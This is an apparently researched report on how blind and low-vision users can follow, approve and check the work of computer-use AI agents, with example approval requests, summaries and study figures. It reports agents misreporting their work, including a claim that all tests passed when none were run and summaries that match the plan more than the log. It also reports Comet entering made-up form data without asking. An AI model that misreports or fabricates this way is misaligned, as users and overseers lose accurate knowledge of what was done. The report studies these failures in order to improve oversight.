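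The programmers had similar trouble inside a single program. One accidentally pressed a shortcut that moved the focus from the chat box to the code editor, then typed text meant for Copilot into an open file. Another found that the focus kept jumping between the chat and the editor, and asked how to get back to the previous window. A third had a success message in Copilot's message list and an error in the terminal, in another part of the window, but checked the terminal only after the interviewer stepped in.

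The simplest remedy is for the user and the agent to take turns. The agent pauses as soon as the user presses a key, and continues when the user tells it to. This is safe, but the user can't do anything else on the computer while the agent is working, which removes much of the reason for delegating the task.

An agent can also operate controls through the system's accessibility functions instead of simulating a mouse and keyboard. OLLA, the agent in the diary study by Kodandaram and colleagues, acts through Microsoft UI Automation, which lets one program operate the controls of another. Many controls respond to these commands without taking the focus, though some programs move it anyway. This method also gives the agent each control's name, so it can report that it chose Narrow in the Margins menu, which means more to a screen-reader user than a report that it clicked a certain point on the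 screen.

Another option is to give the agent its own browser on a remote server. The agent then can't disturb the user's focus, but the user may be unable to read what it is doing.

### When the remote page is only a picture

A screen reader can't read a remote browser that arrives as a stream of images, but providers could send the page's structure instead, including its text and controls. *Arboretum and Arbility* (Oney, Lundgard and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that let blind people share a web page with a sighted helper. Arboretum sent the helper a copy of the page's structure and updated it as the original changed. The same method could work in the other direction, with the agent's server sending the structure to the blind user's browser. Their screen reader could then read the remote page much like any other. Text inside images would remain unreadable, as it is on the original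 page.

Without something like this, a safeguard that relies on watching gives a blind user little protection. OpenAI's Operator, now withdrawn, had a watch mode for sensitive sites such as e-mail, which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. A sighted user who has to keep the page open is likely to notice a message going to the wrong person, but a blind user could keep it open and learn nothing from the picture. They would also pause the agent whenever they moved to another page to look something up.

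Google's advice to monitor Gemini in Chrome raises the same difficulty, although Gemini works in the user's own browser, where a screen reader can read the page. Following an agent with a screen reader is slow, and the page may change before the screen reader reaches the end. It would be better for blind users if the agent clearly described each consequential action and waited for an answer, instead of requiring continuous attention.

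### Approving a train ticket

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October a user in York asks an agent to book a single train ticket to London for next Friday, arriving before eleven. The agent fills in the forms on the website of North Line Trains, a fictional company, and reaches the payment page. It then asks, "I've found your ticket. Shall I continue?"

The user can't tell whether "yes" will open another page or spend money. They also don't know the price, the departure time or which Friday the agent has chosen. If the browser is local they can read the page themselves, but then the agent has saved them little of the work of checking. A better request would be:

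> I'm ready to pay £63 to North Line Trains with your Visa card ending 4417. This is for one single ticket from York to London on Friday 16 October, leaving at 8:02 and arriving at 9:56. I kept the site's defaults of no railcard and no seat preference. You can't refund or change this ticket. You haven't paid yet. Do you want to pay £63, review the details, or cancel?

This takes about 20 seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking rate, and practised screen-reader users often listen much faster. "Shall I continue?" takes only a few seconds, but the user has to guess what they are agreeing to. Hearing the default settings could alone justify the extra time. A blind passenger in Britain may hold a Disabled Persons Railcard, which takes a third off most fares, so the default of "no railcard" could cost them £21. The agent would still have followed its instructions, because the user never mentioned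 the card.

Behind "review the details", the agent should offer a list that the user can read one item at a time:

| Detail | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £63, charged once | The site |
| Paid to | North Line Trains | The site |
| Card | Visa ending 4417 | The user's saved card |
| Route | York to London, single | The user's request |
| Date | Friday 16 October | The agent's reading of "next Friday" |
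| Train | Leaves 8:02, arrives 9:56 | The agent's choice, the cheapest of three |
| Railcard | None | Site default |
| Seat | No preference | Site default |
| Refunds and changes | Not allowed | The site's terms |

The last column shows the user where to look first. They know the route they asked for, but they may have meant Friday the 9th, and they didn't mention a railcard or a seat. Morae already does part of this when it asks clarifying questions. It lists missing details and preset defaults, and creates labelled form controls for changing them. One participant said this made them aware of all the default values the agent had filled in.

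The user should also be able to select an item and move the screen reader to the matching field on the website, so that they hear the site's own text instead of the agent's version. If the agent has misread a date, its approval request will repeat the mistake, but the field will contain the date that the site is about to use.

### How the request should arrive

An approval request shouldn't take keyboard focus without warning. If it opens as a dialog with "Pay" selected while the user is typing, pressing Enter could buy the ticket. The agent can instead play its prompting tone, announce that a payment is waiting, and let the user jump to the request with a shortcut. Focus should then move to the start of the request's text, with the "Pay £63" button after it. The request should stay available until the user answers it, and silence should never count as approval. If the price or anything else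 changes after the user agrees, the agent should ask again.

Research on voice shopping supports giving the important facts first. In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (2026), Shin, Oh and colleagues asked 12 blind or severely low-vision adults in Korea to shop on a real website with Operator. A researcher typed in what participants said (a Wizard-of-Oz study) so that speech-recognition errors wouldn't interfere. According to a summary on the website A11y Paradise, participants wanted the name, price and rating first, and further details on request. The practical limit was three products at a time, compared with five in earlier work on voice interfaces.

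Participants also repeatedly asked to double-check items before they went into the cart, because speech leaves nothing to look back at. Shin and colleagues recommend phrasing these checks as statements instead of questions. That makes sense for a cart, where the agent can announce what it is adding and the user can object. Statements aren't enough for a payment, because a user who says nothing may not have heard. In the train request, the agent therefore begins with statements but waits for an answer at the end. The study excluded actual payment, so it didn't test how people would respond at that point.

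### A precedent from 2018

Blind people had tried approving a sighted helper's actions before AI agents could operate a browser. Oney and colleagues built Arbility, a browser based on Arboretum, in which sighted crowd workers helped with parts of a page that a screen reader couldn't handle. A worker could chat with the user and propose actions by clicking on a copy of the page. The user heard a description of each proposed action and the element it would affect, and could accept it, reject it, move the screen reader to the element, or ask for a clearer label.

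Nine blind participants each used Arbility to find one fact on each of three inaccessible pages. The researchers compared the participants' results with those of blind and sighted people who had worked alone in an earlier study.

| Obstacle on the page | Correct, blind alone | Correct, blind with Arbility | Correct, sighted alone | Time with Arbility | Time, sighted alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
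| Information drawn as a graphic | 0% | 100% | 100% | 418 s | 62 s |
| A button that responded only to a mouse press | 63% | 89% | 90% | 240 s | 93 s |
| Spicy dishes marked only by red text | 14% | 89% | 86% | 304 s | 82 s |

With help, blind participants were about as accurate as sighted people, but they took between 2.6 and 6.7 times as long. They probably spent much of the extra time explaining the task to a stranger and waiting for replies, which would take less time with an AI agent. Four of the nine participants worried about privacy, and one of these four tended to have the most trouble on sites they would hesitate to share.

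Arbility shows that blind users can keep control of a page while someone else does part of the work. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful action. The study didn't test whether participants would reject a bad proposal, and the tasks were fact lookups, so accepting one would have done little harm. Having to approve every click of an errand would probably lead to approval fatigue, so an agent should ask once about the whole purchase.

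People may also approve changes unread if reviewing them is difficult. One of the programmers found the responses of Cline, another coding assistant, hard to review with a screen reader. The programmer often accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code, but acknowledged that this made it harder to notice what had changed. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but someone who approved a non-refundable ticket unread would have to pay for it.

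### What the accessibility guidelines require

The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the main international standard for accessible websites. They apply to the shop's website and to an agent's own chat panel if that is a web page. They cover a desktop agent only where a law or contract extends them to software. Three criteria in version 2.2 matter most here, though they were not written with agents in mind.

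| Criterion | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3.4, Error Prevention | For legal commitments, payments and changes to stored data, the site must let users reverse the action, check their input and let them correct it, or let them review it first | Whether the user or an agent does the reviewing |
| 4.1.3, Status Messages | Assistive technology must be able to present a status message without moving the focus to it | Whether the message is true, specific or necessary |
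| 2.2.1, Timing Adjustable | With some exceptions, users must be able to turn off, adjust or extend a time limit | Whether an agent passes the warning on to the user |

North Line Trains could meet the first criterion by showing the whole order on a review page before payment. An agent could click through that page in a second, and the company would still have complied even though the user had reviewed nothing. A check for input errors would help even less, because 16 October is a valid date even if the user meant the 9th. The approval request therefore has to let the user review the order before the agent pays.

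WCAG's criterion on status messages addresses part of the focus problem. If an agent's chat panel follows it, a screen reader can announce "Waiting for your approval" while the user stays in their e-mail. But Copilot's messages also reached participants' screen readers, and participants still couldn't tell whether Copilot was waiting for them. WCAG also doesn't require an agent to send status messages, so a silent agent could still comply.

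If the train site holds a seat for ten minutes, time might run out while the user is deciding. One way for the site to comply with WCAG is to warn the user before the limit expires, give them at least 20 seconds to extend it with a simple action, and let them extend it at least ten times. The warning will appear on the page, where the agent can detect it but the user may miss it. If extending is free, the agent should request the extension and tell the user. The site may not have to offer one, since WCAG exempts real-time events and time limits that are essential. The company might argue that its limit is essential because other passengers want the seat.

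The same criterion applies to an agent's approval request that appears in a web-based chat panel and expires after a minute. The 20-second minimum would leave little time to respond to the train request, which takes about that long just to hear.

### Passwords, payments and other handovers

The user has to do some steps themselves because the agent shouldn't do them or isn't allowed to. For instance, ChatGPT's cloud browser leaves signing in to the user, and Gemini in Chrome sometimes leaves payment to them. When a blind user takes over, they can't see where the agent stopped, so it has to tell them which page is open, where the focus is, what it has already filled in and what remains to be done. It should also tell them whether it can still read the screen, since they may not notice an icon that shows this.

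In a local browser, the user can then sign in with their own screen reader and password manager. If the browser is remote and shown only as a picture, they can't hear whether the focus is in the password field or whether an error message has appeared after they typed. Typing the password into the chat would be accessible, but it would also reveal the password to the agent, which the handover was supposed to prevent. A remote service therefore needs a text field that a screen reader can use and the model can't read, or a way to move the sign-in to the user's own browser.

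For payments, the agent can fill in everything and leave the final button to the user. As long as it stops there, it can't buy anything without permission, and the user knows for certain who pressed the button. However, taking over at the last step doesn't make the earlier ones correct. In the study by Colazzo and Anzillotti, Comet entered made-up data without asking when the participant was filling in a form on a public administration website. In another task, it chose a product configuration without mentioning that there was a choice. A blind user who takes over at "Submit" could send invented information under their own name. They need the same list of details, and where each came from, as they would for an approval request, even though the agent isn't asking to submit anything.

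The user must also be able to take over when the agent hasn't offered. A stop command should work from any window, because the user may not know which one the agent is using. After stopping, the agent should say what it has done, what it hasn't, and where it has left the focus. Just saying "Stopped" isn't enough if it has already sent one of three messages. When the user hands control back, the agent should read the page again before it acts, since the user may have changed the date or pressed "Pay".

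### An assistant that only gives directions

Another approach is to leave every step to the user. *From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader. When the user asks a question, AskEase collects a screenshot with the focused element highlighted, a structured description of the screen, recent screen reader output and relevant software documentation. It then replies with step-by-step keyboard instructions. A separate shortcut describes the current window and focus, which helps people who have lost their place.

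Twelve screen-reader users tried unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and with their usual sources of help, such as search engines and other AI assistants. They completed more tasks with AskEase and reported less physical demand, effort and frustration. The study didn't compare AskEase with an agent that performs the task, so it doesn't show whether giving users directions is better than doing the task for them.

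Following directions makes some errors easier to catch. If AskEase refers to a menu that doesn't exist, the user finds out when they look for it. They also hear the result of each step, as they do when they work without help. An instruction can still lead them to the wrong setting, but they will know which setting they changed.

The disadvantage is that the user still does all the navigation, which accounts for most of the extra effort of using a computer without sight. That may suit someone who wants to learn a program, but someone who only wants a train ticket would do better to have an agent search for trains and fill in the forms, then get directions for checking the order and paying. Morae partly combines the two approaches. It can explain how to do a task by hand, with the right keys for the user's screen reader, and one participant found this clearer than what the other agents offered.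 Participants in the OLLA diary study wanted agents to do tasks for them, but also to help them learn applications and recover from unfamiliar states.

### What current products provide

Among the commercial products in these studies, Copilot had the most features for screen-reader users. It offered keyboard shortcuts, sounds, automatic reading of replies, and an "accessible view" that presents a reply as plain text. Many participants preferred this view because it was easy to learn and simple to use. One also liked that the focus started at the top and returned to the input box when they closed the view. But another found that the view showed changed code without naming the files, and it had to be refreshed by hand to show new text.

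Copilot's agent mode was the most popular mode in the first session. Two weeks later, 12 of the 15 follow-up participants said they often used Ask mode, which doesn't change files without explicit confirmation, and 10 said they often used agent mode. One participant disliked agent mode because they were never sure they had checked everything and didn't know what step the agent was on. Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as a growing desire for control. Differences between the set task and participants' own work could also explain it, but participants' comments support the researchers' interpretation.

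Comet offered voice control, a shortcut to start it and a way to interrupt its spoken replies, and the participant who used it praised the fluid conversation. These findings describe Copilot in 2025 and Comet in May 2026, and both may have changed since. None of these studies tested ChatGPT's cloud browser, Gemini in Chrome or Claude in Chrome with a screen reader. A blind user considering one of them can use a harmless trial task to find out whether the agent makes its progress audible, whether it moves their focus, and whether they can read the page it is working on and stop it from another window.

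### Low-vision users

Speech doesn't suit everyone with low vision. The engineer who tested Comet had sight in only one eye, with a visual field of less than 3% of the normal range, but he worked with magnification and inverted colours and didn't normally use speech. Someone like him would miss a status message announced by a screen reader unless it also appeared in the part of the screen he was looking at.

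A magnifier user may miss both the agent's click in one corner of the screen and its question in another. Many magnifiers follow the mouse pointer or the keyboard focus. If the agent moves these, the enlarged view may jump while the user is reading, but if it doesn't, the view stays still and the user misses the action. Users should be able to switch with one key between following the agent and staying where they are.

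An approval request should open within the magnified view, or the user should be able to bring it there. The button should show the amount, as in "Pay £63", because a price at the top of a dialog may be out of sight when the user reaches the button. A coloured frame around the page is an unreliable signal. The engineer could see Comet's frame, but at high magnification the edges of the page are usually off the screen.

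Someone with partial sight can also notice that something is happening without being able to follow it. One low-vision programmer could vaguely see Copilot producing text but didn't learn what it contained until the end. The evidence on low-vision users comes from only four people, three in the programmer study and one in the Comet study. That is too few to represent low-vision users, whose sight and habits vary widely.

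### Does the agent have to work the way the user does?

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested whether an agent is easiest to follow when it uses the same tools as its user. They ran two models on the 60 Windows tasks in the A11y-CUA dataset, first normally, then with only a keyboard, and then with a view magnified to 150%.

| Tasks completed | No restriction | Keyboard only | Magnified view |
|---|---|---|---|
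| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 41.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

For Claude, that is a drop from 47 tasks to 25 with the keyboard and 17 with the magnified view. The magnification was mild, since a 150% view still shows about 44% of the screen, and many low-vision people need much higher magnification. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may perform better. The researchers point out that the restrictions only roughly imitated how people use assistive technology.

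Making an agent easier to follow isn't worthwhile if it loses nearly half its successes, because the user then has more failures to find. A blind user needs to know that the agent chose the 8:02 train, and the agent can report that without pressing Tab 30 times to reach it. An agent can also work from a full view of the screen while a low-vision user keeps their magnified one.

The user's own tools matter more at a handover. On one page in the Arbility study, the "Show More" button responded only to a mouse press, which many screen readers don't produce. An agent with a mouse could open that section, but a blind user who took over just before it might be stuck. Before handing over, the agent should check that the keyboard can reach every control the user still needs, and operate any that it can't, unless doing so would commit the user to something.

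## What should a spoken summary of finished work say?

When the agent finishes a task without handing it over, the user depends on its completion report to know how the task ended. A blind user usually hears that report from a screen reader. They can speed up the voice or skip ahead, but they can't tell what the skipped part contained. A shorter report takes less time to hear but may leave out a mistake the agent made.

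### How long answers get

*Say It My Way*, the University of Maryland study of Be My AI, shows how much listening an AI's answers can require. Eleven blind participants tried the photo-description app in the lab, then kept diaries while using it in their daily lives for ten days. The researchers collected 418 conversations, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries.

In the lab, participants entered a median of 20 words per conversation, and the app's answers had a median total of 242. In the diaries, participants entered a median of 10 words, and the app's answers had a median total of 160, which takes 53 seconds to hear at an ordinary speaking rate of 180 words a minute. The researchers counted words because screen-reader users listen at very different speeds. Conversations typically had three turns, but the longest had 21. In one conversation, the app's answers totaled 1,383 words, or nearly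 eight minutes at the same rate.

Part of the cause was that the app was designed to describe the whole photograph before the user could ask anything. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation. One of them was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had to listen to a description of everything else. Another, searching for a TV remote, wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so she could take the next one.

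Long answers could still be incomplete. When one participant photographed a large restaurant menu, the app repeatedly left out sections. She suggested that it list the sections first and then ask which one to read. That would have saved time and let her know which sections she wasn't hearing.

This evidence applies only partly to agents. Be My AI has to guess what the user wants to know about a photograph, while an agent has the user's request and can leave out anything irrelevant, so it has less reason to give a long description. But an agent's omissions may be harder to repair, because the web page it used may have closed or changed, while the user can ask about the same photograph again. The participants were also in no hurry in 85% of the diary conversations, and someone who interrupts other work to hear an agent's report may be less patient.

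### What agents leave out

The largest study of agents' own reports is about programming. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with logs of the agents' actions. Across 5,115 sessions, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims.

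The 9.4% figure understates how complete the reports were. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so a sentence about editing a dozen files would count as reporting only one edit. Most omissions are also harmless, since few users would want to hear which files the agent had opened.

The important actions that summaries leave out are few enough to mention. About 0.3% of the logged actions, or one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. An agent could report all of them without making its messages to the user much longer. An agent that runs errands will send messages and make payments more often, but a single errand rarely involves more than a few of these actions.

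Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. When the agent had followed its plan, the report was usually closer to the log. The comparison used only six broad kinds of action, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But the finding is a reason to write the summary from the log, because a user most needs an accurate account when something didn't go as planned.

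Choosing which decisions to mention is difficult even with the log. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to one of the agent's decisions. They gave eight models the record up to the objection and asked which decision the user should check. No model scored above 0.52 out of 1 for matching the decision the user had objected to, even with an aid that organised the evidence. The test may be too strict, since a session can contain other decisions worth checking. Longer records were harder. Without the aid, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but in only 42% of those in the longest third.

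A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the model alone to select what the summary includes. Ordinary software can list every form field that kept its default and every search that returned two contacts with the same name. The model then only has to sort these items between the spoken summary and a written version.

### Summaries that help people find errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first study used the agent's normal display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants in those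 attempts noticed.

The second study compared three summary formats. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text justified the answer with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format had its own set of tasks, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. But participants' explanations also suggest that the format mattered, because people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

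For the third study, the researchers built a specification with links into the full record. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with this design, compared with 271 with the normal display. Overall accuracy was 77% compared with 73%, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new design (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The researchers suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed.

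These displays relied on screenshots, highlights and colour, and none of the three studies tested a spoken version. The studies support mentioning assumptions in a summary and spending little time on the agent's steps. They also suggest that a tidy summary can make people surer of a wrong result, and a confident voice could easily have the same effect.

### A suggested order

A listener may stop at any point, so the order determines what they miss. Suppose they have the same small chance of stopping in each second. One item takes *t*₁ seconds to say and would save the user an average of *L*₁ seconds of trouble, and another takes *t*₂ and would save *L*₂. Whichever goes second is delayed by the length of the first. The first item should therefore come before the second when

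*L*₁ / *t*₁ > *L*₂ / *t*₂.

In other words, the agent should start with whatever saves the most trouble per second of listening. Some items also make no sense until the user has heard others. Together, these two considerations suggest the following order:

| Order | What to say | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result | The rest makes little sense without it |
| 2 | Anything irreversible | It takes few words, and the user may need to limit the damage quickly |
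| 3 | Departures from the request | The user assumes they got what they asked for |
| 4 | Defaults and choices the agent made | The user may not know there was a choice |
| 5 | What is unfinished | The user may have to do it, or wait for someone else |
| 6 | Where the evidence is | It helps once the user knows what to check |
| 7 | How to undo or correct the work | It helps once the user has found something to change |

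If the main task failed, the summary should say so first. A deadline can also change the summary's order. If the user has 30 minutes to cancel a purchase, the agent should say so when it mentions the purchase, even though instructions for cancelling normally come last.

No study has tested this order with blind users. *Say It My Way* supports part of it, since its participants often wanted an overview before the details. A fixed order should also let regular users learn when to pay attention, but that too is a guess.

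### What the agent saw, inferred or tried

"I submitted the form" can mean three things. The agent may have seen a confirmation page, it may have concluded that the form went through because no error appeared, or it may only have pressed the button. A summary should use different words for each:

| What the agent has | What it should say |
|---|---|
| It saw the result | "The site says it received your form." |
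| It inferred the result | "The form probably went through. I saw no error, but no confirmation either." |
| It only tried | "I pressed Submit, and the page stopped responding." |

Agents' reports often don't distinguish what the agent checked from what it only inferred. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. They drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the unsupported share of all claims is probably lower. In one report, the agent said all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Sun and colleagues describe an agent whose checks of an online service passed because they reused saved responses. The agent had inferred that the connection worked without ever trying it.

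Developers already set stricter rules for summaries that other AI systems will read. The instructions in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tell a model that summarises computer-use runs to trust the screenshots over the agent's claims and note any discrepancy. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps the agent's descriptions of the screen and of its actions but discards its plans. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) requires the summary to describe visible actions without inferring whether they were correct. *GenMem* (2026) requires a run that contains only a final answer to be marked as weak evidence, so that the summary doesn't invent a procedure.

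The same rules would suit a summary for a person, but there is no evidence yet on whether listeners would notice the difference between "I pressed Submit" and "the site received it". An agent can also misread a confirmation page, so listeners still rely on the agent's reading even when the summary reports what the site displayed.

### One log, three summaries

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October a blind user tells an agent: "Report my broken heating to Millbrook Homes, get the first visit you can, and text Sam Reid to ask them to let the engineer in." Millbrook Homes is a fictional housing association. The log reads:

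| Step | What the agent did | What appeared on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entered "Heating not working" in the repair form | The text in the field |
| 2 | Chose the first visit on offer | Friday 9 October, 8:00 to 12:00, selected |
| 3 | Left "Contact me by" unchanged | "Letter" selected |
| 4 | Pressed "Submit" | "Request received. You can change it under My Repairs." |
| 5 | Searched the contacts for Sam Reid | Two people called Sam Reid, with numbers ending 208 and 731 |
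| 6 | Texted the first one | The message, marked "Sent" |

A fluent summary might be:

> I've reported your broken heating to Millbrook Homes, and an engineer will visit on Friday morning. I've also texted Sam Reid to ask them to let the engineer in.

This summary omits both problems: there were two Sam Reids, and Millbrook Homes will send any change to the appointment in a printed letter the user can't read. But the log supports everything the summary does say, except that an engineer will visit, since the site has only received the request. Whether the summary counts as a false completion report depends on which Sam the user meant, and the agent doesn't know.

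A summary in the suggested order would be:

> I sent your heating repair request to Millbrook Homes and texted Sam Reid. I can't unsend the text. You have two contacts called Sam Reid, and I guessed that you meant the one whose number ends in 208, not 731. On the form, I left the contact method as letter, the default. Millbrook has received the request but hasn't confirmed the visit on Friday 9 October, between 8 and noon. The text is in Messages and the request is under My Repairs, where you can change the contact method.

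The agent could also keep the warnings and save the rest for later:

> I sent the repair request and the text, but two things need checking. You have two Sam Reids, and I guessed the one ending in 208. Millbrook Homes will contact you by letter, which is the form's default. Friday's visit isn't confirmed yet.

| Summary | Words, with each digit of a phone number counted | Time at 180 words a minute | Time at 360 words a minute |
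|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 31 | 10 s | 5 s |
| Full | 96 | 32 s | 16 s |
| Short, with warnings | 41 | 14 s | 7 s |

The full version takes 22 seconds longer than the fluent one at the ordinary rate. If the two Sams are equally likely, the extra time is worthwhile as long as texting the wrong one would lose the user more than 44 seconds, which it almost certainly would, because the engineer might find nobody to open the door. But the short version gives both warnings in only about three extra seconds. The fluent summary's main fault is therefore its choice of content, such as repeating the user's own instructions.

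Even the best summary comes after the text message has been sent, so the agent should have asked which Sam the user meant before sending it.

### Names, amounts and dates

Some details are clear on a screen but ambiguous in speech. "Sam Reid" and "Sam Reed" sound the same, so if the user has one contact of each name, the agent should spell the surname. Spelling doesn't help with two people called Sam Reid, which is why the summary above gives the end of the phone number. "Your neighbour" or "the Sam you texted yesterday" would be easier to recognise than digits, if the agent knows this. For an e-mail address, the user may need every letter, and "B for Bravo" is safer than "B", which is easily heard as "D" or "P".

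The agent should give each amount with its currency and what it covers, such as the total with delivery. "Fifteen" and "fifty" are easy to confuse, so for a payment the agent could add the digits, as in "fifty pounds, five zero". Some screen-reader settings skip punctuation, so a listener may miss the minus sign in front of a refund. Clear speech doesn't help if the agent has misread the amount. In *Say It My Way*, the app gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90 and corrected it only after the participant asked whether it was really $69.99.

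Dates should include the weekday and the name of the month, as in "Friday 9 October". Naming the month avoids the ambiguity of "9/10", which can also mean 10 September. The weekday helps the listener catch an error, because someone who expects a Thursday visit will notice if the summary says Friday.

A speech synthesiser may read the reference number "2058" as "two thousand and fifty-eight", which is hard to write down. Putting spaces between the digits fixes the pronunciation, but the spaced number may not work when the user pastes it into a website. The agent should send the spaced version to the synthesiser and keep the original in the text.

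Braille avoids some of these problems, but length still matters. The full summary has about 500 characters, so it takes at least 13 lines of uncontracted braille on a 40-character display, while the short one takes six. Braille readers will therefore also benefit from getting the warnings first.

### A written version and more detail on request

The agent should also save the summary as text so that the user can return to it. Its headings can follow the suggested order, for example "Result", "Can't be undone" and "Defaults and choices". A screen-reader user can then jump to the defaults with the heading key. The page's code has to mark these as headings, because the heading key skips text that is only bold.

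In speech, the agent can leave out empty categories to save time, but the written version should keep their headings. "Unfinished: nothing found" shows the user that the agent checked for unfinished work, whereas a missing heading could mean that it didn't. Two participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues were suspicious when a summary listed few or no assumptions, because they thought it had probably missed some.

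More detail on request would let people choose how much to hear. Some participants in *Say It My Way* wanted a "hurry mode" that gave only the bare minimum. One said that before going out, he would only need to hear that his clothes had no stain. An agent's hurry mode should shorten descriptions but never remove warnings, because users can't ask about a problem they haven't heard of. Users who hear "check two things" know there are two things to ask about.

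Users shouldn't need special prompts to get the right level of detail. The researchers taught participants several ways to steer the app, such as asking for less detail or explaining their goal, but most kept asking ordinary questions. In a University of Maryland news article, Robinson (2026) quotes the researchers calling complex prompting "a workaround for an existing limitation of the technology". An agent could accept plain requests such as "more", "repeat" and "what did you choose for me?"

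There is some evidence that conversational systems suit blind and low-vision users. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026) compared conversational web browsing with screen readers in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people. It reported better task success and user experience with the conversational system, according to *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* in the newsletter A11y explained (2026). The system was a research prototype, and the experiment tested web browsing rather than checking what an agent had already done, so it can't show how long a summary should be or what it should start with.

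Designers can't take the answer directly from existing guidelines. Piro, Verma and Matera surveyed guidelines relevant to conversational browsing and note that most advice on conversational interfaces covers standalone voice assistants and chatbots, which don't stand between a user and a web page. Researchers could usefully test summaries of the same log in different orders and lengths with blind users, include a wrong contact or an unsuitable default in some of them, and count how many of these errors the users catch per minute of listening.

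## What can confirm an action without relying on the agent's word?

However an agent words its summary, the user still relies on it to have read the screen correctly. Independent evidence of the result comes from another source, such as a shop's order record or a message in the sent folder. Blind people already use such evidence to check what an AI tells them, and there is usually more of it for checking an action than for checking a description.

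One way to judge evidence is to ask whether the agent could have written it. An agent with access to the user's calendar can add a note that a frying pan is on its way without having ordered one, so the note doesn't prove that the order was placed. A receipt is better evidence because the shop sends it after accepting an order. But users need to open the receipt with their own screen reader, because if they ask the same agent to find it and read it out, they are relying on the agent again.

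The main kinds of evidence are listed here in roughly the order a blind user should try them:

| Evidence | What it can confirm | Cost with a screen reader | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own record: bank alert, receipt, sent folder, order page | That the action happened, often with the amount, recipient and time | Seconds for an alert, minutes for an order page the user has to find | Leaves out details, or arrives late |
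| Before-and-after comparison of data | Every change to a file, including unrequested ones | Depends on the number of changes | Needs a copy from before, and doesn't show how the result looks |
| The final page, read by the user | What the site is about to accept | Often minutes of navigation | May be only a picture, or have unlabelled controls |
| A sighted person | How the result looks, and problems the user didn't ask about | Waiting, some loss of privacy, sometimes money | Overlooks errors, and may not know what the user wanted |
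| A second AI model | Whether the screenshots fit the request | Seconds to hear the verdict, minutes to follow up an alarm | Shares the agent's mistakes, and raises false alarms |

The service's own records come first because they are mostly short text, and banks and shops need accurate records for their own purposes. A bank alert is usually the quickest to check because it arrives on the user's phone without the user having to search for it. It can also reveal a second charge that they would never have looked for. But it gives only the amount and the payee, so the user needs the receipt to find out what they bought.

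Such records are less useful for revealing that a reported action never happened. If the agent reports an order it didn't place, no receipt arrives, and the user can easily overlook that. Ordinary software could check for a receipt after each reported purchase and alert the user if none arrives within, say, ten minutes.

When the action is irreversible, the order changes, and the first thing to check is the page just before payment, even though it takes longer to read than a receipt.

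### A purchase, a form and a message

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the best-rated ten-inch frying pan under $40 from Copper Lane, a fictional shop. The agent says it has done so. The user's bank sends an alert for $34, and a receipt from Copper Lane lists one ten-inch pan, the delivery address and an order number. Together, the alert and receipt confirm that the order exists and that the size, price and address are right.

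A receipt doesn't confirm that the agent bought the best-rated pan, because it doesn't list the products the agent passed over. To find out, the user would have to repeat the search, which is most of the work they wanted to avoid. A quicker check is to ask the agent which pan came second and open that product page to compare the ratings. If the agent also accepted a free trial of a delivery membership, the bank wouldn't send an alert until the first charge.

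The heating repair request to Millbrook Homes leaves a weaker record. A reference number proves that the housing association received a form, but not what was in it. If the My Repairs page lists the answers, the user can learn there that the contact method is "Letter", even if the agent never mentioned it. Some services don't display a form's answers after submission, so the agent's software should save the text of the page just before it presses "Submit". The saved copy would show what the agent entered, but neither it nor the reference number would prove that an engineer will come on Friday.

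To check the text to Sam Reid, the user can open the conversation in Messages and read the wording, the time and the number ending in 208. This confirms what the agent sent and to which number, but not that the number belongs to the right Sam. Earlier messages in the conversation may show whether it does. If there are none, a reply is the best evidence, since Sam knows whether they were expecting to let an engineer in.

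### Comparing the data before and after

When an agent edits a file, ordinary software can save a copy beforehand and list the differences afterwards. If the user asked for a 5% price increase in column C of a spreadsheet, the list might contain 40 changes in column C and one in column F. The comparison covers the whole file, so it finds the change in column F, which the user would have had no reason to check. It also doesn't use an AI model that could repeat the agent's mistake.

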